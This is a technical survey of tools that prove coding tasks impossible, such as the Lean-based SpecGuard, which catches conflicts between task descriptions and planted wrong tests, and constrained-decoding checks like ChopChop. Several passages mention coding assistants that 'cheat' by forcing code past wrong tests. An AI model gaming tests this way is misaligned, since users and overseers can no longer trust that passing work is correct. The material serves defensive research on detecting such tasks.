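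A formally verified checker can still report the wrong result if the code that prints it is wrong. Philipp's project tested an early version of its checker by swapping two of the exit commands. The altered checker still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Each of the project's tools now comes with a list of everything the user still has to trust, including compilers, the code that reads input files and the code that prints verdicts.

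### Why a tool needs three verdicts

A tool needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", in addition to "possible" and "impossible". Without it, the tool has to report failures such as timeouts as one of the other two. Reporting a timeout as "impossible" blocks legitimate work, while reporting it as "possible" may lead an assistant to force a solution.

A timeout depends on the solver as well as the problem. SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the ALIA logic in the Unsat Core Track* (2025) cover 248 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 answered "unsat" on 225 of them and SMTInterpol on 184, so SMTInterpol gave no answer on at least 41 problems that cvc5 showed to be unsatisfiable. Tools can also time out on solvable problems, as NOPE does.

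A rejected certificate is also inconclusive, because the checker may not support a rule used in the proof, or the solver may have written a faulty proof of a true result. A tool should report "impossible" only when a checker has accepted a certificate, and "possible" only with a program and evidence that it meets the specification. An inconclusive verdict should include the reason, because allowing more time may resolve a timeout but won't help if the checker lacks a rule.

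### What a useful report contains

A certificate can convince a checker without helping the person who has to fix the task. For the web application, a useful report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement refuted | No s and e satisfy s = 15, e ≥ 60 and e ≤ s |
| Assumptions | A running export does not count as user activity |
| Proof | The three inequalities add up to −45 ≥ 0 |
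| Clashing requirements | The idle limit, the export time and the rule that exports need a live session |
| Smallest changes | Raise the idle limit to 60 minutes, or limit exports to 15 |

The assumption about user activity is easy to overlook. If a running export did reset the idle timer, the requirements would be compatible, so a developer who knows that it does can reject the report without reading the proof.

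The tool should also check that the assumptions are consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *ProofPulse* (2026), a tool for the verification language Dafny, detects proofs that succeed only because of such a contradiction. In one example, a contradictory precondition was enough to prove that 2 equals 3. An impossibility proof based on contradictory assumptions is worthless for the same reason. Values that satisfy all the assumptions would show that they are consistent.

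Some tools already provide several parts of such a report. The Spectra tools highlight the conflicting guarantees in the engineer's editor. They can also simulate a counterstrategy step by step, as Maoz and Ringert describe.

The smallest change is harder to define. A solver can calculate the lowest workable idle limit, 60, if the other requirements stay the same, but only the client can choose between longer sessions and shorter exports. The report should therefore offer both. The tool should also test each proposal against the whole specification, because it may still conflict with another requirement, such as the 30-minute cap on idle sessions. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) does this for reactive systems, using an existing synthesizer, Strix, to check whether a specification is realizable.

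## Can a conflict between a task and its tests be proved before coding starts?

A solver's certificate starts from requirements already written in logic, so a tool has to translate a coding task's description and tests into logic before it can prove that they conflict. SpecGuard, which Biyani and Dvijotham published in October 2026, uses language models for the translation and the proof assistant Lean to check the result. It runs before the coding assistant starts work, so it can warn the user before the assistant can cheat.

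Researchers call this kind of translation autoformalization. A proof about the translation applies to the original task only if the translation is faithful, that is, if it preserves the task's meaning.

### Three agents and a proof checker

SpecGuard takes a description, a codebase and a set of tests. It treats the description as correct. The tests may be wrong, either by accident or because an attacker changed them. The code may be wrong too, so SpecGuard uses it only to interpret the description. Three agents, all running on the same language model, do the translation:

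1. The SpecAgent reads the description and explores the codebase, but cannot see the tests. It writes a Lean function, called run, that computes the intended output for any input. It receives some example inputs that indicate which behavior matters, and its instructions forbid it from writing a separate answer for each one.
2. The TestAgent translates each assertion in the tests into Lean. It records the situation that the assertion tests and the result it demands, without judging or correcting them.
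3. The Certifier writes a connector, which turns each tested situation into an input for run and compares the output with the demanded result. The connector returns "true" if they agree, "false" if they disagree and "none" if the specification cannot represent the situation.

SpecGuard hides the tests from the SpecAgent because a wrong test might influence the specification, which would then match the test. This protection is incomplete, since the agent still reads code that an attacker may have changed.

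Each agent gets up to ten turns to correct errors that Lean's compiler finds. SpecGuard then combines the three parts and uses Lean to prove that the connector handles every assertion and that at least one assertion fails.

### From a bug report to a Lean proof

One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. According to Django's *DateFormat.Y() is not zero-padded*, a short bug report, the format code Y should always produce a four-digit year padded with zeros, but it doesn't seem to do so for years before 1000. The report never mentions the year 1, but its rule implies that this year should appear as 0001. The altered test demands 001. SpecGuard proves the conflict as follows:

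1. The SpecAgent defines run(year) as the year written as text, with zeros added on the left until there are four characters.
2. The TestAgent records that one assertion formats a date in the year 1 and demands "001". It records another assertion, about the year 999, in the same way.
3. The connector compares run(1) with the first demanded text and run(999) with the second.
4. Lean computes run(1). The text "1" has one character, so the function adds three zeros and returns "0001". This is not equal to "001", so the first assertion fails.
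5. Lean accepts the theorem that the connector handles both assertions and at least one of them fails.

The year 1 is a witness input, because the description allows only 0001 and the test allows only 001.

The proof uses Lean's "decide" command, which, according to Lean's documentation, tries to prove a statement by evaluating it in Lean's kernel. No one has to search for a proof, because the specification is a function that Lean can run on the tested inputs. The Django theorem depends on no extra axioms, unlike Szeider's theorems, which rely on compiled code.

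A person could check the year-format specification by eye, but others are longer. For a task about dates in web traffic, the SpecAgent wrote 192 lines that read three date formats, handle leap years and work out the century of a two-digit year. The altered test required 38 seconds for a time that ends in 37. Of the seven translated assertions, only the altered one disagreed with the specification.

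### What the proof covers

The conclusion that Biyani and Dvijotham want is

there is no f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)

where Spec(f) means that the program f behaves as the description requires, and Test(f) means that it passes the tests. Lean's computation involves only the function run, but the rest of the argument is short. Any program that agrees with run returns "0001" for the year 1, so it fails the test too.

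This argument works only if the description allows a single output for each tested input. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes another Django task whose description allows more than one. The issue requires that a date field stop crashing when it receives an extremely large year, month or day, but does not state what the field should return. The test requires "0-0-0". If the SpecAgent wrote a function that returned the submitted values, which would also stop the crash, Lean could prove that this function fails the test. But the issue and the test do not conflict, because a program that returns "0-0-0" satisfies both.

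A specification of the form φ(x, y), which can accept several outputs for one input, would avoid this error. A test would then conflict with the description only if φ were false for the output the test requires. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses specifications of this kind for real software issues, but to verify fixes, not to find conflicts. SpecGuard's agents can also choose a coarser output, such as whether the field crashes. The connector should then return "none" for the assertion about "0-0-0", since the specification doesn't determine the answer.

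SpecGuard finds only conflicts that appear on a tested input. If the description contradicts itself, the SpecAgent must still resolve the contradiction somehow to write one function, and the proof won't reveal it. SpecGuard also cannot prove the other kinds of impossibility, such as missing information or a language that is too small, because each tested input can still have an acceptable output. It excludes requirements that concern only side effects, concurrency or termination.

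A proof that the description and the test conflict does not show which one is wrong. SpecGuard assumes that the description is correct, so it treats the test as wrong. If the description is out of date, the conflict is still real, but the fix is to update the description.

### Three verdicts and five levels of evidence

SpecGuard's verdict is "conflict", "no-conflict" or "inconclusive". A no-conflict verdict does not prove that a program satisfying both the description and the tests exists.

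The result for the matrix-stacking task should be inconclusive. Its specification computes the dimensions of stacked matrices, while the altered assertion changes an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The connector can handle the two assertions about stacking, but it returns "none" for the product.

Biyani and Dvijotham distinguish five levels of evidence for a conflict:

| Level | What supports the verdict |
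|---|---|
| Model judgment | A language model's opinion |
| Execution-checked | A generated specification that disagrees with a test when someone runs it |
| Property-tested | General properties checked on many generated inputs |
| Formally certified | A theorem that Lean's kernel has checked |
| Human-verified | A certificate, plus a person's comparison of the translations with their sources |

They did not evaluate property testing. The levels rank how independently someone can check the evidence, but a higher level does not guarantee a more accurate verdict. For example, a certificate based on a bad translation can be wrong about a task that a model judges correctly. Execution and certification also differ less than their names suggest, because in SpecGuard both come from running a generated function on the tested inputs. The certificate removes the need to trust the software that ran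 the function.

### Results on altered SWE-bench tasks

The main experiment used 349 SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes to the tests, in the style of ImpossibleBench. An altered task counts as detected if SpecGuard correctly reports a conflict, with either a certificate or execution evidence, and as missed if it reports no conflict. A false positive is a conflict reported on one of the same tasks with its original tests.

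| Model | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False positives | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% | $0.43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% | $0.70 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% | $1.14 |

The certification rates are so close that chance could explain the differences between models. Detection rates varied more, mainly because the two Claude models produced many more verdicts supported only by execution evidence. Such verdicts made up about 23 percentage points of the Claude models' detection rates, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

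GPT-5.6 Sol's rates on the altered tasks are averages of three runs, in which the certification rate ranged from 49.6% to 53.3%. The other models had one run each. The false-positive rates combine certified and uncertified verdicts, so they don't measure how often SpecGuard issues a certificate for a sound task.

### Does it do better than asking a model?

The comparison system was the five-vote judge whose false alarms came up earlier. It could read the code, run the tests and return any of the three verdicts. The figures here are all for GPT-5.6 Sol with only the altered tests available:

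| | Judge | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Conflicts called sound | 39.8% | 8.1% |
| Conflicts left inconclusive | 0% | 34.9% |
| Sound tasks called conflicted | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Cost per task | $0.84 | $0.26 |

SpecGuard's miss rate is about a fifth of the judge's, but it did not detect more conflicts. It returned "inconclusive" on many tasks that the judge would have approved. If the user lets inconclusive tasks proceed, 43.0% of the conflicted ones get through, compared with 39.8% for the judge. The judge also raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantages are its lower cost, its certificates and its ability to return "inconclusive" instead of a verdict.

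The judge never returned "inconclusive" by majority, but disagreement among its five votes could still have been a sign of doubt. For example, a user could send a task to a person whenever the votes were split. The published comparison uses only the majority, so it does not show how well this would work.

### Showing the agent both versions of a test

SpecGuard's detection rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points when the TestAgent received both the original and the altered test, with no indication of which was which. The rate reached 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84% to 89% for the other models. Certification rose by 11 to 19 points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 51.1% to 67.0%, and the cost increased to $0.46 per task.

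Comparing the two versions of a test shows which assertion is in dispute, so the agents have less to translate and connect. A user would have both versions when somebody edits an existing test, but not when a new test was wrong from the start.

This setting also allows an estimate of what Lean adds. Biyani and Dvijotham built an alternative that writes the specification in Python and runs the tests against it. Given both versions, the Python alternative detected 74.8% of the conflicts at $0.45 per task, while SpecGuard detected 73.9% at $0.46. Writing the specification in Lean therefore made little difference to detection or cost, even though the Python alternative could import the project's own code.

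### Which conflicts are hard to certify

The success rate depends on what the specification has to represent. These are the averages for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the assertion depends on | Tasks | Certified | Inconclusive | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of changes to stored state | 18 | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Explicit inputs only | 81 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| The behavior of a surrounding framework | 202 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
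| Software or data outside the project | 5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Test data stored in the repository | 28 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| A heavy algorithm | 15 | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

SpecGuard usually gives no answer when a heavy algorithm is involved, but it is rarely wrong. When an assertion depends on stored test data, the agents may reconstruct the data incorrectly and then reach a confident but wrong verdict.

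The results also include certificates for conflicts that the description may not support. In 51 tasks, the altered assertion concerns something the issue never mentions, and Biyani and Dvijotham consider "inconclusive" the right verdict for these tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol certified a conflict in 32.0% of its runs on them. These certificates, about 9% of the model's total, counted as successes in the scoring. Some may still identify a wrong test, such as the one with the wrong matrix product.

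### A valid proof that never reads the test

According to the Lean reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning. To assess whether the certificates met this condition, one annotator with more than two years of professional Lean experience reviewed 60 of them, 15 from each model. The annotator judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. The faithful certificates included all 30 from the Claude models, 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3.

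If the 12 out of 15 are typical, GPT-5.6 Sol produced faithful certificates for about 41% of the altered tasks, not 51%. This estimate is rough because the audit covered so few certificates per model, and a second annotator might have judged some of them differently. The audit sampled only certificates for tasks the researchers had altered, so it provides no evidence about certificates SpecGuard may have issued for sound tasks, where a bad translation does the most harm.

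One of the certificates concerns matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue implies that saving a certain figure should succeed, but the altered test expects an error. The SpecAgent's specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector returned "false" for the assertion without comparing anything. The verdict and the proof were both correct, but Lean would have accepted the same proof whatever result the test expected, including a successful save. One way to catch this fault would be to replace the expected result with the specification's own output and check that the assertion then passes.

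The certificate for a task about copying data was weak. The issue reports that copying a variable changes its type, and the altered test requires the copy to differ from the original. The specification copies every field unchanged, so it amounts to saying that a copy is identical to its source. This proves the conflict but omits how the type changed.

### Where the pipeline fails

SpecGuard failed to detect the conflict in 793 of 2,094 attempts across all four models and six full runs. In half of these failures, the connector handled some assertions but not others. Logically, one failing assertion is enough to prove a conflict, but SpecGuard's theorem also requires the connector to handle all the others. Some of these partly handled attempts may therefore have contained enough information for a proof. In another 18% of the failures, the Certifier produced no usable connection.

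Wrong verdicts accounted for 153 failures. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 of them and traced 69% to the connector, 20% to the specification, 8% to the translation of the tests and none to Lean's proof checking.

The connector is difficult because the SpecAgent and TestAgent work separately and may describe the same situation in different terms. For example, the specification might take a year as a number, while the test creates a full date, saves it and reads it back. The Certifier has to decide which details matter. Its instructions forbid it from working backward from the required result or replacing the situation with a simpler one.

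Isolated functions are easier to specify formally. For 180 of 187 competition-style problems (96.3%) from the VERINA collection, Lean proved SpecGuard's specification equivalent to a human-written one. This is good evidence that the models can formalize a clear, self-contained problem, but not that they can model a large codebase.

### Conflicts outside SWE-bench

GPT-5.6 Sol also detected conflicts in 80 of 95 altered LiveCodeBench tasks, a higher rate than on SWE-bench. All 80 had execution evidence, but none were certified. Of the other 15 tasks, four received wrong predictions and 11 were inconclusive. Neither the detection rate nor the number of certificates alone describes how well the system works.

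Biyani and Dvijotham then collected 22 naturally occurring conflicts from Python projects on GitHub. They searched 2026 issues and pull requests for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and confirmed each conflict from the discussion and the code change. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine cases, wrongly found no conflict in one, and was inconclusive in 12. The paper's detailed results list certificates for eight of the nine reported conflicts, although its opening figure gives nine certificates.

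These eight certificates show that the method can work on mistakes that nobody planted. But the sample is small. The researchers also wrote each task description from evidence of what the developers intended, so the descriptions may be clearer on the disputed point than those an assistant normally receives. Since all 22 cases were real conflicts, the test doesn't measure false alarms.

No other group appears to have published a replication of SpecGuard by early December 2026.

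### Tests that demand more than the description

Several other studies from late 2026 look for a related fault, in which a test requires something that the description never mentions. The task is still possible because a program can satisfy both, but a developer who sees only the description may write a correct program that fails the test.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for this fault in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Claude and GPT models judged every assertion in the tests that a fix had to pass. If either family flagged an assertion, agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the task description but differed in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on them. A task counted as faulty only if its tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable, which happened in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks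 (55%).

Anyone can run the rejected fix and confirm that it fails, but deciding whether it is a reasonable reading of the description takes judgment. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that neither the description nor the code settled the disputed detail. Zhang and colleagues repaired some tasks by adding the missing requirement. In one task, adding one sentence raised a model's success from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

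Aggarwal and Hu have two models read the description and the tests, and their system flags a task if both rate the tests as too specific. It flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had identified as faulty and 4% of those known to be sound. To check the flags by execution, they had a model loosen the flagged tests. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones, although a loosened test may also accept a wrong patch. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) instead analyzes the test code for dependencies on names, file paths and exact values that the description omits. The analysis found about 93% of these dependencies, and about 89% of those it reported were correct.

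This fault makes SpecGuard's false positives harder to interpret. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened. *PAIChecker* (2026) reports that in 13.6% of the same set, the code change behind the task does not properly match the issue. Some of SpecGuard's alarms on unaltered tasks may therefore point to real faults. Even then, "conflict" may be the wrong verdict, because an unstated requirement is not a contradiction.

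### What wrong and inconclusive verdicts cost

All the altered tasks contained a conflict, but contradictions are much rarer in unaltered tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited 731 coding tasks with the help of language models and 23 engineers. They classified the main problem in 15 tasks (2%) as a contradiction between the description and the tests. In one, the description specified one type of argument and the test passed another. A further 141 tasks had tests that imposed unstated requirements.

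Suppose that 21 of every 1,000 tasks are conflicted, as in that audit, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rates apply to them. A user could then expect roughly these results:

| Tasks the user holds back | Conflicted tasks stopped, out of 21 | Sound tasks stopped, out of 979 |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judge calls conflicted | 13 | 23 |
| Those SpecGuard calls conflicted | 12 | 59 |
| Those SpecGuard calls conflicted or inconclusive | 19 | 235 |

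The last row shows the trade-off that Biyani and Dvijotham report. Holding back inconclusive tasks as well raises the share of conflicts caught from 57% to about 92%, but withholds about 24% of sound tasks.

If 2% of tasks have conflicts, about one in six of SpecGuard's conflict verdicts would be correct, compared with about one in three of the judge's. Half of SpecGuard's conflict verdicts would be correct if about 10% of tasks had conflicts. Conflicts could be that common where attackers can change the tests or where nobody reviews them. These estimates are rough because the detection and false-positive rates come from different tasks than the 2% figure, and natural conflicts may be harder to detect than planted ones.

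A false positive does less harm if the user can quickly see that it is wrong. In the Django example, a developer could decide whether the conflict is real from a report containing only the year 1, the two required outputs and the sentence from the issue. The judge can also give reasons, but SpecGuard's certificate identifies the exact assertion and computation behind the verdict.

An inconclusive verdict doesn't have to stop the work either. The user could let the assistant proceed with permission to stop and flag the task. That permission sharply reduced cheating by some models in experiments by Zhong and colleagues. If forcing the code to pass a test could remove a security defense, it may be worth having a person read the test first.

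## Can a model be stopped mid-program when no valid completion exists?

SpecGuard looks for a conflict before a coding assistant starts work. Another kind of check runs while the model writes and intervenes as soon as no continuation could make the program valid.

### One token at a time

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as "return", "+" or a single digit. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the code so far. The software that runs the model picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it, and continues until it picks a special token that ends the text. This procedure does not guarantee that the resulting program is valid.

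Constrained decoding tests each token before appending it. If the code so far plus the new token is still the beginning of some valid program, the software keeps the token. Otherwise it picks another.

The simplest version enforces only the language's grammar, which catches few errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. About 6% of the compilation errors were grammatical, and the other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text.

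An ordinary compiler can't test partial programs for type errors because it treats its input as a complete program. It might reject "1 + myString" even though the model might continue with "1 + myString.length", which is valid.

### A partial program as a set of programs

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, treat a partial program as the set of all complete programs that begin with it. A new token is acceptable when

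there is a program t among the completions such that φ(t),

where φ(t) means that t has the required property. This is a realizability question in which the completions are the permitted programs, and the software asks it again for every token.

In ChopChop's example, the prompt asks for a sum of odd integers whose total is even, such as 5+7. Suppose the model has written 1+2, and the most likely next tokens are "+" and "2". ChopChop rejects "+" because the even number 2 would then stay in the sum whatever followed. It accepts "2" because the resulting text, 1+22, can still become 1+221, where both numbers are odd and the total is 222.

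### Testing infinitely many completions

A ChopChop user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that remove programs without the required property from a set. For the text 1+2, the tool works as follows:

1. It divides the text into numbers and symbols. The last number may be finished or not, so there are two readings, one ending in 2 and one ending in a longer number that starts with 2.
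2. For each reading, it starts with a parser for the whole grammar and takes the parser's derivative for each number or symbol in turn. The derivative is a parser that has already read that item and accepts only what may follow.
3. It converts the resulting parsers into a set of programs, S. This set is infinite because a sum can always continue, but its description is finite because it refers to itself. S contains 1+2, 1 plus any longer number that starts with 2, and any member of S plus another integer.
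4. It applies the pruners. One keeps only numbers that end in an odd digit. The other keeps only even totals, using the rule that a total is even when its two parts are both even or both odd.
5. It tests whether anything is left. It first assumes that every part of the description is empty, then marks a part as nonempty once it finds a member, and repeats until nothing changes.

For 1+2, the test finds members such as 1+221. For 1+2+, the set has two parts. The first is 1+2 plus an integer, and the second is any member of the set plus another integer. The first pruner removes the number 2, which empties the first part. The second part can only be built from existing members of the set, so it is empty too.

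The question is undecidable in general, as it is for grammars, so some pruners have to approximate.

### Which mistakes a check can afford

A check can accept a partial program that has no valid completion. This wastes time, but ChopChop still never returns an invalid program as long as it can test the finished one. If a check sometimes rejects partial programs that the model could have completed, its rejections don't prove that no valid completion exists.

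Nagy and colleagues call a check complete if it never rejects a partial program that has a valid completion. They prove that adding a complete check to either of two common methods of picking tokens never lowers the probability of producing any given valid program.

In the first of two applications the researchers tested, the model has to rewrite a short program as an equivalent one. The pruner uses an e-graph, which compactly stores the programs that can be reached from the original through rewrite rules, such as turning x + y into y + x. The check is complete relative to these rules, but it rejects programs that are equivalent for reasons the rules don't cover. The researchers found eight such programs among 600 outputs from the two comparison methods.

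The second application enforces type safety in a subset of TypeScript. The set of well-typed programs has no finite description of the kind ChopChop uses, so the pruner keeps some ill-typed programs but never removes a well-typed one. For example, it checks an argument against a function's type only after the model has written which function it is calling.

The tests used 10 rewriting tasks and 72 TypeScript tasks, with three small models and five settings for the randomness of token choice. A rewriting run succeeded if the result was equivalent to the original. A TypeScript run succeeded if the code compiled, even if it did the wrong thing.

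| Task and model | No constraint | Grammar only | ChopChop | Mündler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0 of 50 | 1 | 45 | |
| Rewriting, CodeLlama 7B | 13 of 50 | 23 | 41 | |
| Rewriting, CodeLlama 13B | 13 of 50 | 15 | 38 | |
| TypeScript, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 214 of 360 | 126 | 274 | 337 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama 7B | 308 of 360 | 289 | 339 | 351 |
| TypeScript, CodeLlama 13B | 259 of 360 | 236 | 319 | 347 |

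In these rewriting runs, the prompt told the models to mark where their code began and ended. Without that instruction, ChopChop succeeded in 118 of 150 runs and the other two methods in none. Enforcing only the grammar had little effect in the rewriting runs, partly because an English sentence could pass as a series of function calls. On TypeScript, it reduced successes because the grammar covered only part of the language. The tool by Mündler and colleagues did best on TypeScript because it supports more of the language.

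ChopChop's checks added 49 to 564 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama 13B normally takes 81 milliseconds per token on the same hardware, so writing TypeScript took two to three times as long with the checks.

### The cost of rejecting valid code

The type checker by Mündler and colleagues can reject code that has a well-typed completion, which is the opposite of ChopChop's error. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects text. The checker searches for operations that could turn the number into text. It finds `num.toString()`, so it lets the model continue that way but not close the call immediately. The checker skips very complex types so that the search ends, which means it can miss a valid completion.

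On average, the method cut compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP when models wrote code from a description. The relative gain in correct solutions was only 3.5%. The median time per task rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* and found that it usually reduced the share of correct solutions. At the lowest randomness setting on HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them. The results probably differ in large part because Mündler and colleagues used their method only to replace programs that had been generated without constraints and failed to compile, while Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program.

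The tool rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that a small model had written without constraints. In one, the model called a function, isPalindrome, before defining it, which TypeScript allows but the tool doesn't. Under constraints, the model called the existing function isNaN instead, and the program gave wrong answers.

The same study used a complete grammar check on TOML, a format for configuration files. The smallest model's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1%, while the largest model's stayed at 62.5%. When the researchers made the check incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign, the largest model's share fell to 1.9%. A check that rejects valid code can therefore make a capable model's output much worse, and its rejections don't prove that no valid completion exists.

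### An empty set before the first token

Before the model writes anything, the set of completions contains every program in the grammar. If a complete check finds this set empty after pruning, no program in the grammar has the required property, so the task is impossible. NOPE and NAY prove the same kind of result. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it could be completed before the model writes any code.

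For example, suppose the grammar allowed only sums of exactly three integers. Three odd numbers always have an odd total, so ChopChop's two pruners would leave nothing, and the algorithm would stop without a program.

An empty set after the model has written part of a program, such as 1+2+, shows only that this beginning can't be completed. A run that ends without a program proves the task impossible only if the software kept every alternative and a complete check rejected them all. In the experiments, the software went back only one token after a rejection and stopped after 150 seconds, so a failed run was inconclusive.

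As with other grammar-based proofs, the verdict holds only for the chosen grammar. Only 72 of the 809 TypeScript tasks that Nagy and colleagues considered were solvable in their subset of the language. The user also has to trust the pruner, because ChopChop produces no certificate and doesn't check that the pruner keeps every valid program. If the pruner keeps some invalid programs, a nonempty set doesn't prove that the task is possible.

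Neither application tested this verdict. The rewriting tasks always had a solution, because a program is always equivalent to itself. The TypeScript tasks were chosen to be solvable, and even if they hadn't been, a typical function would compile if it just returned a fixed value of the right type.

### Why types are easier than correct behavior

The type of an expression depends on the types of its parts, so a pruner can process a whole set of expressions at once, for instance by keeping only those that produce a number. Correct behavior, however, depends on the values a program computes for every input. Expressions of the same type can compute different values, and a pruner that had to track all these values might never finish. A compiler can check the types of a complete program, but whether even one such program behaves correctly is undecidable in general.

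Type errors also tend to create dead ends sooner than errors in behavior do. If a TypeScript program assigns a new value to a constant, no later line can make it compile. But a function that should return the larger of x and y can still be correct if it begins by setting its result to 0, because the next line can replace that value. Even a perfect check for correct behavior would therefore accept many bad beginnings.

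Rewriting tasks avoid part of this difficulty because the user has already supplied a correct program, and the rules generate others from it.

### Using solvers and compilers as the check

*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pruners with a solver so that the check can take values into account. It translates a partial C program and its safety rules into constrained Horn clauses for Z3. In one example, the model requests memory for `x` and then writes `*x = 16 / num`. The request may have failed, and `num` may be 0. Later code can't undo either error, so every completion is unsafe.

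If the solver proves that the translated constraints cannot be satisfied, no safe completion exists. If the solver times out, the tool can reject the token without proof that no safe completion exists, or accept it provisionally and check the longer program later. The experiments used the second option with CodeLlama 13B on 77 tasks. Between 22% and 25% of the queries reached the five-second limit. Proving that no safe completion existed took a median of one or two milliseconds, and showing that one did took one to two seconds. The paper illustrates the method's effectiveness with examples but gives no success rate for whole programs.

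In *Projectional Decoding*, Chen, Hernández López and Babikian (2026) represent the unfinished program as a graph and stop generation early if no valid continuation remains. For small programs that answer questions about scenes, their method's output was valid 73% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 61% when only the grammar was enforced. They suggest backtracking to fix the remaining failures, many of which may come from earlier choices that led to a dead end.

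Stopping the model doesn't identify the mistake. In one TypeScript task, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to reduce its value. ChopChop would block the later line, but the mistake was in the declaration. Nagy and colleagues report that models usually fail to recover in such cases and may add useless comments or longer and longer arithmetic.

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev et al., 2026) instead returns an error message while the model is still writing. The tool fills the gaps in a partial Rust program with placeholders and runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. In the paper's example, the model makes "tag" refer to part of a message, deletes that part, and then starts to use "tag" again, which Rust forbids. Constrained decoding could only block the next character, but with the error message the model can go back to the earlier line and store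 a copy.

They designed the placeholders so that the compiler never rejects a partial program that has a valid completion, and proved this in Lean for a small Rust-like language. Unlike constrained decoding, the method doesn't need token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that don't expose them. Compared with giving the model compiler feedback only at the end, it reduced compilation errors and improved functional correctness in most combinations of the seven models and two kinds of Rust task tested.

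## Is the task impossible, or only its formal translation?

All the methods described so far prove something about a formal text, such as a set of formulas, a grammar or a Lean function, but the person who wants the program usually wrote the request in ordinary language. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof can support a false verdict. In the audit by Biyani and Dvijotham, Lean had accepted several proofs that rested on bad translations.

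### Three ways to mistranslate a task

A mistranslated requirement can create a conflict that isn't in the request. *Requirements analysis*, Amazon's account of a feature in its AI coding tool Kiro, describes a property-management website that must remove a property's record when the owner deletes the property and must also retain deleted records for audits. If the translator takes "remove" to mean deleting the record from the database, the formulas contradict each other and a solver correctly returns "unsat". But if the client only wanted the record to disappear from the owner's screen, one program can satisfy both requirements.

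A solver can report a conflict in a situation that never occurs if the specification omits background knowledge. Suppose a shop's software must charge a customer's card when the customer submits an order, and must not charge it when the customer cancels the order. The specification allows the customer to do both at the same moment, and then no response satisfies both rules. In the real shop, a customer can cancel an order only after submitting it, but nobody wrote this down because everyone in the business knows it.

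An omitted requirement has the opposite effect and hides a real conflict. In the web application discussed earlier, the idle limit and the long exports conflict only because exports must run inside a live session. If the translator leaves out that rule, the solver finds no conflict, and the coding assistant starts work on an impossible task.

Let B(x) mean that, according to the background knowledge, situation x can occur. Let R(x, y) mean that response y satisfies every translated requirement in that situation. A tool that looks for conflicts asks whether

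there is an x such that B(x) and, for all y, not R(x, y).

Leaving a fact out of B can only add conflicts, because the specification then has to cover more situations. Leaving a requirement out of R allows more responses, so it can only remove conflicts. A mistranslated requirement can add conflicts if the formula is stricter than what the client meant, or remove them if it is weaker.

### How Kiro checks requirements

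Kiro turns a user's description of a feature into written requirements, a design, a list of tasks and finally code. Amazon added the requirements check on May 12, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026). It is an optional step before the design. Amazon describes the process as follows:

1. A language model rewrites vague requirements as testable ones.
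2. A language model translates each requirement into an SMT formula, several times over.
3. A solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent.
4. The solver looks for conflicts between requirements and for situations that no requirement covers.
5. Kiro turns each problem it finds into a question with two options, to keep the requirement or to change it in a specific way.

The requirements follow a set of sentence patterns called EARS, as in "WHEN a customer cancels an order, THE system SHALL refund the payment". Each sentence becomes an implication from the condition to the response. The formal model also contains background facts, for example that a duration cannot be negative.

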